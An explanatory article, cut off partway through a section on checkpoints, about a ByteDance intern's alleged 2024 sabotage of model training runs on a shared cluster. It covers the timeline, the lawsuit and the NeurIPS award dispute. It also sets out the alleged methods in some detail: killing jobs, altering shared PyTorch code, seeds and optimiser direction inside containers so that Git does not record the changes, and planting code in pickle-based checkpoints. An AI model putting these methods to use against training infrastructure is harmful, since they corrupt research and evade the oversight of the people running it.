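# The ByteDance intern's 2024 sabotage of model training runs

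## What is the case, and how is a model trained on a shared cluster?

Tian Keyu was an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In June and July 2024 he tampered with code and disrupted AI model training in his own team's research project, according to a company notice summarised in Shine's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. ByteDance dismissed him that August and sued him in November for 8 million yuan (about US$1.1 million). Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported in October 2026 that a court had ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages. *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of a Chinese news portal, relays Bloomberg's report. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), by the Chinese technology publication 字母榜.

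字母榜 reports that Tian admits interfering with another intern's programs but disputes many of the other allegations, while several former colleagues have given a far more serious account under their own names. He worked on ByteDance's commercialisation technology team, which handles advertising technology. The company maintains that the interference did not affect its online operations, according to a 2024 report by Wu of the technology news site TechNode. The dispute therefore concerns research jobs on shared machines, and understanding it requires knowing how such a job works and which parts of it other people can reach.

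### What a training run does

The kind of model in this case is a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program feeds the model a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is large when the output is bad. It then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. The update is θ ← θ − ηg, where θ is the parameters, g is the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter) and η is the learning rate, a small number that the researcher chooses. A training run is one execution of this program, which often repeats these steps hundreds of thousands of times over days or weeks, using a new batch each time.

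The arithmetic is repetitive, which suits GPUs, processors that do thousands of multiplications at once. Training a large model takes many of them. In a common arrangement, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own slice of the batch. The GPUs then exchange their gradients, average them and apply the same update, so that all the copies stay identical. No GPU can begin the next step until the slowest one has sent its gradient, so if one process out of 64 freezes, the other 63 have to wait. Researchers measure a run's computing use in GPU-hours, so 64 GPUs working for a day use 1,536 GPU-hours.

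### One job, from submission to result

Suppose a researcher wants to train a model that generates images from captions, using 64 GPUs for five days. She will run the training job on a shared cluster, a pool of linked machines where several people or teams run jobs at the same time.

She starts with her own copy of the code, which she edits in her own directory. It usually comes from a repository that the whole project shares, so much of what she runs is colleagues' work that she has at most skimmed. Her settings (the learning rate, the batch size, how often to save) go into a configuration file, which is normally hers too.

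Her code is short because it loads libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. The main one is probably PyTorch, an open-source framework that supplies the model's building blocks, the update rule, and the code that reads data and passes it to the GPUs. Hardly anyone reads a library's code before using it. On a cluster, a team often shares one installation of its libraries, kept on a shared disk or in a container image (a packaged copy of an operating system with everything installed), and everyone's jobs start from it. This saves days of sorting out incompatible versions.

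The data are nearly always shared, because a collection of captioned images can fill hundreds of terabytes, which is too much for people to make private copies. Teams also share data they have already processed. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026), an article in a Chinese business publication, describes an example from the former colleagues' account, in which an image project with fewer than 100 GPUs ran its text through an existing language model ahead of time and saved the resulting numerical features on the group's shared server. Later runs could then read the features from disk instead of computing them again.

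Next she needs starting parameters. These can be random, but often she will load a checkpoint, a file that saves a model's state partway through training so that someone can resume the run or reuse the model. It may come from her own earlier run, a teammate, or a public model-sharing site such as Hugging Face. Besides the parameters, a full checkpoint holds the running averages that the update rule keeps for each parameter, the step number and the state of the random-number generator. With two running averages per parameter and four bytes per value, a full checkpoint of a billion-parameter model takes up about 12 gigabytes. Files of this size go on shared storage, and colleagues commonly load each other's checkpoints.

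Now she submits the job, which consists of a request for 64 GPUs and the command that launches her program, to the scheduler. This is the software that decides when and on which machines every user's job runs. Her job may wait minutes or days until enough GPUs are free at the same time. The scheduler then starts one process on each GPU and tracks whether the processes are still running, but it does not ordinarily check whether the model is learning anything.

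At eight GPUs per machine, which is common, she gets eight machines. She has sole use of the GPUs until the job ends, but she shares the network between the machines and the disks behind them with the cluster's other users. If a job takes only some of a machine's GPUs, another user's job may run on the rest. Some clusters also let people log in to a machine directly, outside the scheduler. ByteDance's team seems to have worked partly this way. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) relays the former colleagues' account, in which at least one machine had a designated owner and another member of the team could also log in to it.

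Every few steps during the run, her program records the loss, the size of the gradient and the number of examples processed per second. These metrics usually go to a dashboard that her team can also see. She checks the loss curve in the morning and again before bed. A healthy curve falls steeply, then slowly, with some jitter and an occasional spike. It is difficult to tell from the curve alone what caused a spike.

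The program also saves a new checkpoint every hour or two, and the last good one is the result. It is hers in the sense that she made it, but she puts it where colleagues can find it, and they test it or start their own runs from it.

The only private parts of this chain are her edits, her settings and, for a few days, her GPUs. For the rest, she relies on the good faith of people with access and on isolation, the technical barriers that keep one user's code, files and permissions from affecting another user's jobs.

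### Why laboratories share, and how they divide

Laboratories have researchers share machines, though separate ones would be safer, because the GPUs used for training cost tens of thousands of dollars each and are hard to get in large numbers. In 2024, United States export controls also barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced GPUs. GPUs also lose value as newer generations appear, even when they sit idle.

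Researchers use GPUs unevenly: someone might train a model for a week, then spend two weeks reading results and rewriting code. If ten researchers each need 64 GPUs for a third of the time, giving them all private machines would take 640 GPUs, of which about 427 would be idle on average. Their average need is about 213, so a shared pool of 256 could serve them if they accept some waiting. A pool can also devote nearly all its GPUs to one large run for a month, which private machines can't do.

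Teams that share a cluster usually divide it by quota. A quota is the share that a team or project may use, set either as a number of GPUs at one time or as a budget of GPU-hours. Many schedulers let one team borrow another's unused quota and return it on demand. The scheduler then ranks queued jobs by priority, and on many clusters an urgent job can stop a less urgent one, which later resumes from its last checkpoint. Interruptions are therefore ordinary on a shared cluster, and a researcher whose job died overnight has no particular reason to suspect that someone interfered with it.

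A quota also determines which ideas get a proper trial, and managers change it as their priorities change. The former colleagues describe such a change in Tian's team. According to 字母榜's summary of their statement, ByteDance started a video-generation project called Goku in April 2024 and at first gave it about as many GPUs as the text-to-image project that Tian worked on. From June, the allocation shifted towards Goku, which also got priority for newly rented GPUs. Shine reports that ByteDance's notice said Tian was motivated by discontent over the allocation of resources. Tian denies this and says he was never short of GPUs, according to 字母榜.

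### Why honest runs differ

Engineers can seldom check a suspicious run simply by running it again and comparing the results, because the same code on the same data doesn't always give the same model.

Training uses random numbers to set the initial parameters, shuffle the examples and, in many methods, add noise. A computer generates these numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting value called the random seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. Two runs with different seeds see the data in a different order and end with somewhat different models.

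In a run on many GPUs, the seed also helps divide the examples among the processes. PyTorch does this with a component called the distributed sampler. In its original form, the sampler shuffles with a seed equal to a fixed number plus the number of passes already made through the data, as 字母榜 explains, so every process produces the same shuffled list. With 64 processes, the first then takes items 1, 65, 129 and so on, the second takes items 2, 66, 130 and so on, and all 64 together cover the list without overlap. If the processes shuffled differently, some examples would turn up on several GPUs in one pass and others on none.

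Fixing the seed still does not make two runs identical, because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. The order in which they add numbers can therefore change the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits than that, but they add thousands of numbers in parallel, and in some operations the order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Changing the number or model of GPUs also regroups the sums. The first difference may be in the seventh digit, but because each step starts from the parameters produced by the previous one, it can grow over thousands of steps until the two sets of parameters are plainly different. The models usually still perform about equally well. PyTorch has settings that force a fixed order of operations,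 but they slow training and do not guarantee the same result on other hardware or with another version of the library.

Researchers account for this variation by expecting scores to fall within a range. If five untampered runs of a recipe score between 70.6 and 71.5 on a test, a sixth score of 70.7 would not be surprising. Sabotage that lowered the score by half a point could easily be mistaken for the effect of an unlucky random seed.

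### Stopping, wasting and corrupting

Someone who wants to harm a colleague's training run can stop it, waste its computation, or corrupt its result without anyone noticing. These attacks differ in what the victim loses and how soon the victim finds out.

A stopped run disappears from the list of active jobs, so the researcher quickly learns that it stopped, though not necessarily why. Checkpoints limit the loss. If the program on 64 GPUs saves every two hours, a stop at a random moment loses one hour of work on average, or 64 GPU-hours, and at most 128 GPU-hours, plus the time to queue and reload. Meanwhile, the GPUs return to the pool for others to use. But a run that stops every 90 minutes and saves only every two hours never advances.

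A job can waste computation while still holding its GPUs. One process may wait for a message that never arrives while the other 63 wait for it, the program may run at a fraction of its normal speed, or the updates may have gone so wrong that further training won't help. In all of these cases, the scheduler may still show the job as running, so the waste can continue until a person checks. If a 64-GPU run hangs at ten in the evening and nobody looks until eight the next morning, it wastes 640 GPU-hours that nobody else could use.

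Corruption does the most harm to research, and GPU-hours are a poor measure of that harm. The run finishes and the curve looks plausible, but the model is not the one that the code and data should have produced. The five days on 64 GPUs (7,680 GPU-hours) are lost, and the researcher may also drop the idea under test because it appeared not to work. Alternatively, the corruption may make the wrong method look better, and the error goes into a paper. Colleagues may load the checkpoint and carry the fault into their own runs. Going back to an earlier checkpoint helps only if the researcher knows that there is a fault and roughly when it began.

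These kinds of harm can overlap, since a corrupted run also wastes its GPUs, and a clumsy attempt at corruption may just crash the program. The distinction matters here because the two sides disagree about which kinds took place. According to 字母榜, Tian said in a podcast interview that he had GPT write a program that made another intern's program stop or hang. That amounts to stopping a run and, for as long as a hung program held its GPUs, wasting them. His former colleagues allege that he also corrupted training runs. 字母榜 could find no court ruling on their allegations, and the text of the first-instance judgment was not yet public.

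## What happened at ByteDance in 2024?

The case became public in October 2024, about two months after ByteDance dismissed Tian. The record of that summer therefore comes from later accounts. ByteDance and a few unnamed insiders gave theirs in late 2024, and Tian and his former colleagues followed in October 2026.

### From the first interference to the dismissal

ByteDance's internal notice dated the interference to June and July 2024, and other early reports roughly agree. Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, cites a company insider who placed the incident at the end of June. Wu relayed a report from Jiemian, a Chinese business news site, that also gave June.

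The former colleagues describe a campaign that lasted from March to July, according to *田柯宇发誓，说谎会「终生研究受挫」* (2026), an article by the Chinese WeChat publication 动察Beating. Tian says it lasted about ten days and that he intervened manually roughly five times, 凤凰网科技 reports.

ByteDance could check its own records, which makes its dates more credible. But a company writing a disciplinary notice has reason to include only the acts it can document, so June and July may just be the months for which it had proof. The colleagues worked on the affected projects, but by their own account nobody suspected sabotage at the time, and they traced that spring's faults to Tian only in hindsight.

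Only the former colleagues have described in detail how the team came to suspect him. On 30 July, they say, a team member investigating a faulty job found altered PyTorch code on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had logged in. The team leader asked Tian why, and he said he had wanted to study the code. The next day another colleague found files in Tian's personal directory that looked like tools for disrupting training. In August the company's security department questioned him. 凤凰网科技 looked up three of the people who signed this account and found that two were joint first authors on Goku, the video-generation project, so at least those two were close to the work.

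ByteDance then dismissed Tian. It has said only that this happened in August, and it made no public statement until the story broke in October. Company insiders later said it had first left the matter to his university because he was still a student, according to a late-November report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*.

### The rumours of mid-October

On Friday 18 October, an anonymous message spread through several groups on WeChat, China's main messaging app. The Hong Kong newspaper am730 quotes it in *TikTok母企字節跳動實習生向AI訓練模型「投毒」被炒 否認損失慘重*. According to the message, an intern had broken into a leading technology company's large-model training and injected destructive code, which made the results unreliable and might force the company to train again. It gave figures of more than 8,000 affected GPUs and a possible loss of over ten million US dollars. The quoted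 text does not name the company, but within a day ByteDance was answering questions about the allegations.

Two more anonymous posts appeared the same Friday on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. An account called "JusticeFighter110" posted an audio recording and alleged that it captured the intern admitting to uploading malicious code. A separate page claimed the audio was fake. Chen describes both posts in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*, a report for the South China Morning Post (SCMP), but does not vouch for either.

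A denial attributed to Tian also circulated. According to am730, he told a WeChat group that he had left ByteDance after finishing his paper, and that someone else had then used the opening to alter the model's code and blame him. The evidence for this message is weaker than am730's wording suggests, because 动察Beating traces it to a screenshot shared between groups, and screenshots are easy to fake. am730 adds that ByteDance's internal investigation had already concluded that the intern was responsible.

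### What ByteDance confirmed and denied on 19 October

ByteDance replied the next day with a statement on Toutiao, its own news platform. It confirmed that:

- an intern on its commercialisation technology team had maliciously interfered with model training in one of that team's research projects;
- it had dismissed the intern in August;
- it had reported the intern's conduct to industry bodies and to his university, and had left further action to the university.

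It denied that:

- the interference had affected its official commercial projects or its online business;
- the interference had reached its other work, including its large models;
- the intern had ever worked at the AI Lab, another ByteDance research unit (his social media profile and some press reports, it added, were inaccurate);
- the rumoured figures for GPUs and losses were right. It called them seriously exaggerated.

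ByteDance named neither the intern nor the project. It offered no motive, no dates for the interference and no loss figure of its own.

These denials are narrower than they first appear. A research project is not an official commercial project, so months of lost research would be compatible with the statement. Calling a figure exaggerated also leaves room for a smaller loss. Some reporters read more into the statement than it contained. Lv, for example, wrote that the incident had no impact on "the project", although ByteDance had confirmed interference with a project's training.

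Readers on Toutiao were sceptical, though their comments were anonymous and nobody has verified them. Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model* reports that one commenter claimed the sabotage had lasted several months and made the team's research worthless without directly affecting the product line. The former colleagues made a similar claim under their own names two years later. PC Gamer reports that other commenters disputed the statement about the AI Lab and insisted that the commercialisation technology team was part of it. If they were right, the denial was about how the company classified the team and had little bearing on what he did.

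ByteDance spoke of a single research project, but the former colleagues count two, a small image-generation project and then Goku. They also say that the faults took up the time of infrastructure engineers from outside the team. ByteDance had brought in people from Seed, its large-model group, to help keep Goku's training stable. If the colleagues are right, the interference didn't affect the company's large models, but it may have taken time from some of the engineers who supported those models.

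### Doubao and other errors in the coverage

The most common mistake in English-language reports is the claim that the intern sabotaged Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, or the language models behind it. VCPost's *TikTok's Parent Company Fires Intern for Sabotaging Training of Popular AI Model* (2024) named Doubao as the affected model and cited the BBC. But the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* mentioned Doubao only in a background sentence about its popularity, and reported that ByteDance said its language models were unaffected.

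GhanaWeb's *ByteDance terminates intern after AI training disruption incident* gave both versions, first that the intern had allegedly disrupted operations related to Doubao and then that the company's language models were not harmed. Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* said he had broken into the company's "language model infrastructure". Futurism guessed that the unnamed project might be one of ByteDance's AI products, many of which carry the Doubao name.

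Translation probably contributed. The Chinese message used the term "large model" (大模型), which people in China also use for large image and video models, but an English-speaking reader in 2024 would tend to think of a chatbot.

The evidence that the sabotage did not affect Doubao is fairly good. ByteDance had a commercial interest in saying so, and Lv's insider, who said the same, worked for the company. The former colleagues are more credible on this point because they accuse Tian of far more than ByteDance does and have no evident reason to play down the damage. The projects they say he disrupted all involved image or video generation.

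Other errors are smaller. Fortune's headline for Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024) continues with "caused $10 million in damages", stating the rumoured loss as fact. Several English reports, including Wu's and Lv's, turned the rumour's "over ten million" into tens of millions. Futurism took the rumours to be that the intern had stolen thousands of GPUs and gone to jail, but the message am730 quotes was about code injected into jobs running on them. am730 and 聯合新聞網 call him a doctoral student, while Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, called him a master's student. Yicai's description fits Bloomberg's later report, relayed by 凤凰网科技, that he finished a master's degree at Peking University in the summer of 2025.

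### The November notice and the lawsuit

ByteDance gave its staff a fuller account on 5 November, in a notice from its committee on corporate discipline and professional ethics. The notice also covered many other cases. ByteDance had dismissed 103 people for misconduct that year and referred 11 of the cases to the police, according to Lv, in *ByteDance Fires 103 Staff for Misconduct, Referring 11 Cases to Police*. The total included contractors and interns, according to TechNode's *103 ByteDance employees dismissed for corruption and other misconduct* (2024). Most of the offences Lv specifies in the police cases were bribery.

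The entry on the intern gave only his surname, but it included the dates, method and motive that ByteDance had left out in October. ByteDance said, in general terms, that he had written and tampered with code to attack the training jobs of a team research project, and that this had wasted resources. It gave his motive as discontent over resource allocation, which Tian denies.

The head of an AI institution, whom Yicai does not name, also attributed the conflict to resources, as well as to a disagreement over technical direction. Yicai does not explain how this person would know.

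The company also said it had reported him to the Sunshine Integrity Alliance and the Enterprise Anti-Fraud Alliance. Companies use such alliances to cooperate against fraud, and Yicai mentions Alibaba and the appliance maker Midea as members. Other large employers can therefore learn about a report like this even without a court case.

Within three weeks, ByteDance brought a civil suit for damages and a public apology in the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing. According to an article carried by 凤凰网科技 in July 2026, the court accepted the suit on 25 November, which means only that it agreed to hear the claim. The Chinese press reported the acceptance two days later.

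Company insiders told reporters that ByteDance, which had already dismissed Tian and reported him to his university, sued him because of his behaviour after the dismissal. According to 聯合新聞網, they claimed that while the matter was still being dealt with, he repeatedly denied attacking the training jobs, blamed another intern, and complained to the police that people were spreading rumours about him. The insiders said ByteDance concluded that he had no sense of having done wrong, and sued to show that it was serious and to deter others.

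Yicai heard much the same from a company insider. The version in the article carried by 凤凰网科技 matches 聯合新聞網's almost word for word, so these reports probably come from one briefing and do not confirm one another. The insiders also spoke for a company that had just sued the intern.

Tian contradicted them in his 2026 podcast interview, according to 动察Beating. He said he had not tried to shift the blame to someone else and had never denied what he did. He said he did go to the police, but because ByteDance had asked him whether he knew who was behind the online posts and he wanted the police to find out. He said he had checked with the company before going.

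Both sides agree that he went to the police but disagree about why. A police record of the complaint might settle this, but none has become public. The evidence that he blamed another intern consists of the insiders' claim and the WeChat screenshot. They support each other, which makes his flat denial harder to accept, but neither is strong enough to prove that he did.

### The NeurIPS award

Nine days after the court reportedly accepted the suit, Yicai wrote that a paper with Tian as first author had won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2024. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is among the most prestigious annual meetings in AI research. The organisers presented the awards at the opening session in Vancouver on 10 December, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #NeurIPS2024 award winners* (2024).

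The paper, "Visual Autoregressive Modeling", is about generating images. Earlier autoregressive models built a picture patch by patch, predicting each patch from those before it. The new model predicts the whole image at a low resolution and then at successively higher ones, as NeurIPS explains in its announcement. On a standard test of how closely generated images resemble real ones, the method cut the score from 18.65 to 1.73 (lower is better) and ran about 20 times faster, according to 动察Beating.

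Tian was the first of the prize-winning paper's five authors. TechNode's *Sued ex-intern from ByteDance reportedly wins an award* (2024) reports that ByteDance's commercialisation technology department produced the paper with Peking University. Tian had disrupted research in the same department, and ByteDance was suing him.

ByteDance had published only the intern's surname, so at first some readers were unsure whether the paper's lead author was the intern in the lawsuit, and SCMP reported on the speculation. Once people had made the connection, they argued about whether it should matter. In an open letter, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, critics accepted that the paper was "technically sound" but accused Tian of serious misconduct and urged the research community to reconsider the award. NeurIPS answered that it judges papers on their scientific merit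 and does not separately consider their authors, according to 动察Beating. Some readers welcomed this, including aritang, a blogger who had read the accusations and was glad they had not swayed the reviewers and the award committee.

The disagreement depends partly on when the interference began, which is disputed. Tian and his co-authors put the paper online in the spring of 2024, before the interference started according to ByteDance's chronology. The former colleagues say he began a few weeks before the paper's release and first targeted another autoregressive image project in the same team. If that is true, the misconduct is harder to separate from the paper, because it would have held back competing work just as his own was about to appear.

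## How were the training runs disrupted, according to each account?

Tian and his former colleagues disagree about method as well as dates. He admits only to interfering with another intern's program, while they allege that he also corrupted training runs. ByteDance gave no technical details in either its October statement or its November notice.

Most of the technical detail comes from anonymous sources. On 18 October 2024 a list of accusations appeared on GitHub, and the newsletter ChinaTalk translated it into English in *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* (2024). That December *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an unsigned open letter, repeated the list and added to it. Tian gave his side in an interview with Bloomberg, published on 7 October 2026, according to *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇初创企业募资3000万美元* in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Chinese-language outlets,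 including the technology site IT之家, relayed the interview within a day or so.

| Claim | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Tian wrote and tampered with code to attack his team's training jobs | ByteDance's notice of November 2024, as 聯合新聞網 quotes it | Accusation by the party with the best records, which soon sued him; no method given |
| He used a Hugging Face weakness to put destructive code in a shared model; results rose and fell, and AML, an engineering team, could not explain why | Rumour and unnamed sources, in TechNode and am730 | Unverified |
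| He altered shared PyTorch code, killed jobs, planted a backdoor and changed colleagues' models | GitHub text in ChinaTalk; the open letter | Anonymous allegation; another GitHub page called its main exhibit, a recording, a fake |
| A colleague found altered PyTorch code on a machine that only Tian and its owner had logged in to | Former colleagues' statement of October 2026 | Signed allegation; no known court ruling on it |
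| He shut down another intern's program to free computing for other researchers | Tian to Bloomberg, in 凤凰网科技 and IT之家 | Admission, from someone who benefits if readers believe he did no more |
| He corrupted other people's training to free computing for himself | The same interview, in am730's October 2026 article | Third-hand; four closer retellings contradict it |

### What ByteDance accused him of

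In the Chinese text of the notice, quoted by 聯合新聞網, ByteDance accused Tian of attacking training jobs by "writing and tampering with code" and similar means. Tampering means changing existing code, such as a colleague's script or a shared library. Someone could write a small program to shut down a colleague's job without doing that, and Tian's account to Bloomberg does not mention changing existing code.

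If ByteDance chose the word "tampering" carefully, it was accusing him of more than he admitted in that interview. But the word may be a disciplinary committee's loose term for any misuse of code, and the notice does not identify whose code he changed.

ByteDance named wasted resources as the harm and did not mention spoiled results, which would have been the more serious charge. That fits a campaign of stopping and freezing jobs, though a company might also prefer not to tell its whole staff that it could no longer trust months of research.

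Some English reports were more specific about the accusation than the quoted notice. A Reuters report, carried in Asia Financial's *ByteDance Sues Intern For $1.1 Million Over ‘AI Sabotage’* (2024), said Tian had allegedly made unauthorised changes to the training model's code. It also said the sabotage took place in ByteDance's infrastructure for training large language models, although ByteDance had denied that its large models were involved. Tian did not respond to an email from Reuters.

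ByteDance's account deserves more weight than the anonymous ones because the company had access to the machines, the login records and Tian himself. But it was also preparing to sue him, and it has published none of those records. Bloomberg reported that the court found Tian had breached his contract, a finding consistent with any of the alleged methods.

### The Hugging Face rumour

The business news site Jiemian gave the first technical explanation. According to TechNode's summary of its report, the intern exploited a vulnerability in Hugging Face to inject destructive code into models shared within ByteDance. The trained models then performed erratically and fell short of expectations.

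TechNode reports this as Jiemian's finding, but am730, which seems to summarise the same mainland reporting, calls the Hugging Face part a rumour. Lv also attributes it to online rumours. Lv and TechNode differ on what the intern used. Lv writes of "Hugging Face malware", which is a harmful program, while TechNode describes a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets someone run such a program.

The idea is technically plausible because loading some kinds of checkpoint can run code hidden in the file. Someone could plant such a file where colleagues would trust and load it, without needing a flaw in Hugging Face's own website or software. This may be how an accusation about model files became a story about Hugging Face.

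The rumour also claimed that results rose and fell for no visible reason and that AML could not find the cause. TechNode expands AML as "automated machine learning", although ByteDance's usual name for the group is Applied Machine Learning. 聯合新聞網 credits the same claim to IT之家, without mentioning Hugging Face. Its Chinese wording is nearly identical to am730's, so the two probably come from one text. None of these reports names an engineer who worked on the problem.

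If the symptoms were real, they would be evidence against the idea that Tian only stopped jobs. A stopped run usually produces no final result, whereas results that vary more than normal suggest a change in the data, the updates or the saved parameters. But an accidental bug can cause the same variation, and AML's failure to find the cause would be just as consistent with a bug.

In their later statement, the former colleagues also said that infrastructure engineers from outside the team spent time on the faults, which is similar to the AML claim but does not confirm it. ByteDance did not mention Hugging Face or AML in its statement of 19 October.

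### The anonymous texts and the recording

In ChinaTalk's translation, the people who wrote the GitHub text present themselves as Tian's former colleagues. They accuse him of attacking the cluster for at least two months, which was as far back as they could trace at the time. They allege that he:

- changed the cluster's PyTorch code, including random seeds and optimisation, which would corrupt runs;
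- killed processes at random in jobs that used several machines, which would stop or freeze them;
- used checkpoints to open a backdoor (a hidden way to log in), from which attacks started automatically;
- altered the parameters of colleagues' models, so that nobody could reproduce their results;
- attended the daily meetings about cluster faults and adjusted his methods to his colleagues' theories.

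The open letter gives a more detailed account of the same events. Its writers allege that Tian also interfered with data loading and with the direction of the optimiser, the part of the program that applies the update θ ← θ − ηg. They do not specify how the direction was changed. Changing the minus sign to a plus would push the parameters towards a higher loss. A full reversal would show on the loss curve almost at once, so if this happened and went unnoticed, the change must have been partial or occasional.

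They also explain how such changes could have escaped notice. They allege that Tian made the changes inside the containers where colleagues ran their jobs. Programmers usually track changes to a project with Git, which records who changed which line and when. But Git tracks the project's own code and would not normally record a change to the copy of PyTorch installed in a container. A researcher could therefore check her project's entire history and find nothing wrong.

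The letter extends the interference from at least two months to five, and covers at least two projects. Two months matches ByteDance's dates of June and July, and five matches the former colleagues' later dates of March to July. The two figures are compatible because the first is a minimum. Between October and December, colleagues may have found older traces or begun to blame Tian for every unexplained fault from that spring.

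Neither text offers much that an outsider could check. The open letter promises to present "all relevant facts and evidence" but contains no logs and none of the allegedly altered code. The GitHub text links to an audio recording, which it describes as investigators questioning Tian. It also says its writers would accept legal responsibility for their evidence, release more if necessary, and give up their anonymity to confront him.

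The speaker in the recording appears to confess to uploading "malicious code", according to *ByteDance fires intern for AI sabotage* (2024), an article on the German technology news site it-daily. ByteDance's statement the next day did not mention the recording, which the other GitHub page called a fake.

Even if the recording is genuine, the phrase "malicious code" is ambiguous. It could mean an altered copy of PyTorch, but it could equally mean a program that kills a colleague's job, and Tian has since admitted to having such a program written. An investigator's follow-up questions about which files he changed would be much more informative than the phrase.

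ChinaTalk asked industry contacts whether the story was believable. They broadly agreed that one very capable intern could have done all this alone if the company's security was lax. This makes the accusations possible but falls far short of proving them.

The former colleagues' signed statement strengthens the claim about PyTorch because it gives a date, a machine and login records that ByteDance could confirm or refute. It is unknown whether any of them also wrote the 2024 texts. If they did, the signed statement adds accountability to the earlier accusation but is not an independent source.

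### What Tian told Bloomberg

Tian told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's program to free up computing power for other researchers, according to 凤凰网科技. He admitted this was wrong and called it a "vigilante act", a phrase 凤凰网科技 prints in English beside its translation. He also said he had been retaliating in kind against someone, which implies that the other intern had done something similar first, but the retellings provide no evidence of that. He said he would act more wisely if he could go back knowing what he knows now.

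IT之家 gives the same purpose, as do an article by the robotics outlet 机器人前瞻, carried by 凤凰网科技, and 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元* (2026). According to two of these four accounts, he shut down a program. 机器人前瞻 and 聯合新聞網 call it a project, which could mean a whole line of research. "Program" fits better with his podcast interview, in which he described making another intern's program stop or hang, according to 字母榜.

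am730's October 2026 article has a very different version. In it, Tian admits that he considered other people's projects less valuable than his own, and that he deliberately disrupted and contaminated their training to free computing for himself. am730 reprinted this from CTi News, a Taiwanese outlet, which took it from the mainland outlet 鞭牛士, which in turn cited Bloomberg. The article also has him accused of attacking other departments, although it later gives ByteDance's statement that the affected project belonged to the commercialisation technology team, his own.

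The four closer retellings are much more likely than am730's to reflect what Bloomberg printed. Am730 or one of its sources may have combined Tian's remarks with the older accusations against him. But the agreement among the four only helps establish what Tian said, because they all draw on one interview in which he was the only source for his own intentions.

Tian has elsewhere described a GPT-written program and about ten days of interference, although the phrase "shut down another intern's program" sounds like a single act.

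His admission is harder to reconcile with the denials that company insiders attributed to him in 2024. One insider told EyeShenzhen (2024), an English-language news site, that he had blamed another intern for interfering with the code. Someone who had only stopped jobs could honestly deny altering code. But the insiders cited by 聯合新聞網 said he had denied attacking the training jobs at all, and that denial would be false on any reading of his 2026 account. Tian says he never denied what he did.

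### For others, for himself, or neither

Only some of the alleged methods fit the stated purpose of freeing GPUs. Killing a job frees its GPUs, but a frozen or corrupted run still occupies them, and the researcher may need more GPUs later to repeat the run.

Tian's stated purpose of freeing GPUs would therefore explain why programs stopped in his podcast account, but not why they hung. A crude tool may have caused the hanging by accident. It could also mean that he wanted to obstruct the other intern and only later justified this as freeing GPUs.

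In am730's version, contamination would free up computing power only indirectly, if bad results persuaded a colleague to give up or managers to move the quota to a project that seemed to be doing better. The open letter alleges a plan of this kind, to eliminate competing research and monopolise the team's resources. Such a plan would take weeks or months to work and would fail if anyone suspected sabotage.

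If Tian did only kill jobs, it may be difficult to tell whom he meant to help. On a cluster with a scheduler, the freed GPUs normally go to whichever job the scheduler ranks highest, which could be a stranger's or his own. ByteDance's scheduler records, if it kept them, would show whose jobs ran next. If his own jobs consistently ran next, the claim that he acted "for other researchers" would be hard to believe, though one or two such cases would prove little.

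For the cluster's security, how the runs were disrupted matters more than who benefited. If someone kills a 64-GPU run ten times and the run saves a checkpoint every two hours, at most 1,280 GPU-hours of work are lost. The researcher knows about each stop, and the models she saves are still sound. The company mainly needs to find out why one user could end another's job, and to remove that ability.

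Suppose instead that someone alters a shared library, and ten runs, each using 64 GPUs for five days, load it before anyone notices. That puts 76,800 GPU-hours of work in doubt, including work by people the saboteur never meant to harm. Even after dismissing the saboteur, the company has to find out when the library was changed, remove every altered copy, and decide which models and conclusions from that period it can still use.

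An insider who acts for others' benefit would also be harder to find by looking at who gained. Comparing Tian's successful runs with his colleagues' failures might have pointed to him if he was helping himself, but probably not if he was freeing GPUs for whoever came next.

The evidence that Tian killed or froze jobs is strong, because he admits it. The evidence that he altered shared code is weaker but substantial. His former colleagues allege it under their own names, and ByteDance's word "tampering" is at least consistent with it. The colleagues or ByteDance could help most by publishing the altered PyTorch code from 30 July, which anyone could compare line by line with the official release of the same version. The colleagues say they found the altered code on just one machine, but the damage could still have spread, because in a run that averages gradients across all its GPUs, bad gradients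 from one machine change every copy of the model.

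## How can one user's code reach another user's training run?

An operating system sets a program's permissions according to the account that started it, regardless of who wrote the code. When a researcher starts a training job, all the code the job loads therefore runs with her permissions, including a colleague's helper script, the team's copy of PyTorch and any code hidden in a checkpoint.

A user can interfere with a colleague's training run without breaking into her account, by changing something that her job will load. He can also interfere directly if his own account has rights over her files, her processes or the machines she uses. Isolation has to address both routes, and it always makes collaboration harder, because colleagues use most of these same rights every day to help one another.

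### Checkpoints that can run code

PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the manual section on saving and loading, describes a checkpoint as a set of plain files holding the model's numbers, plus a file that describes how to put them back together. That file is in pickle, Python's general-purpose format for saving objects. Researchers share checkpoints freely and tend to think of them only as data.

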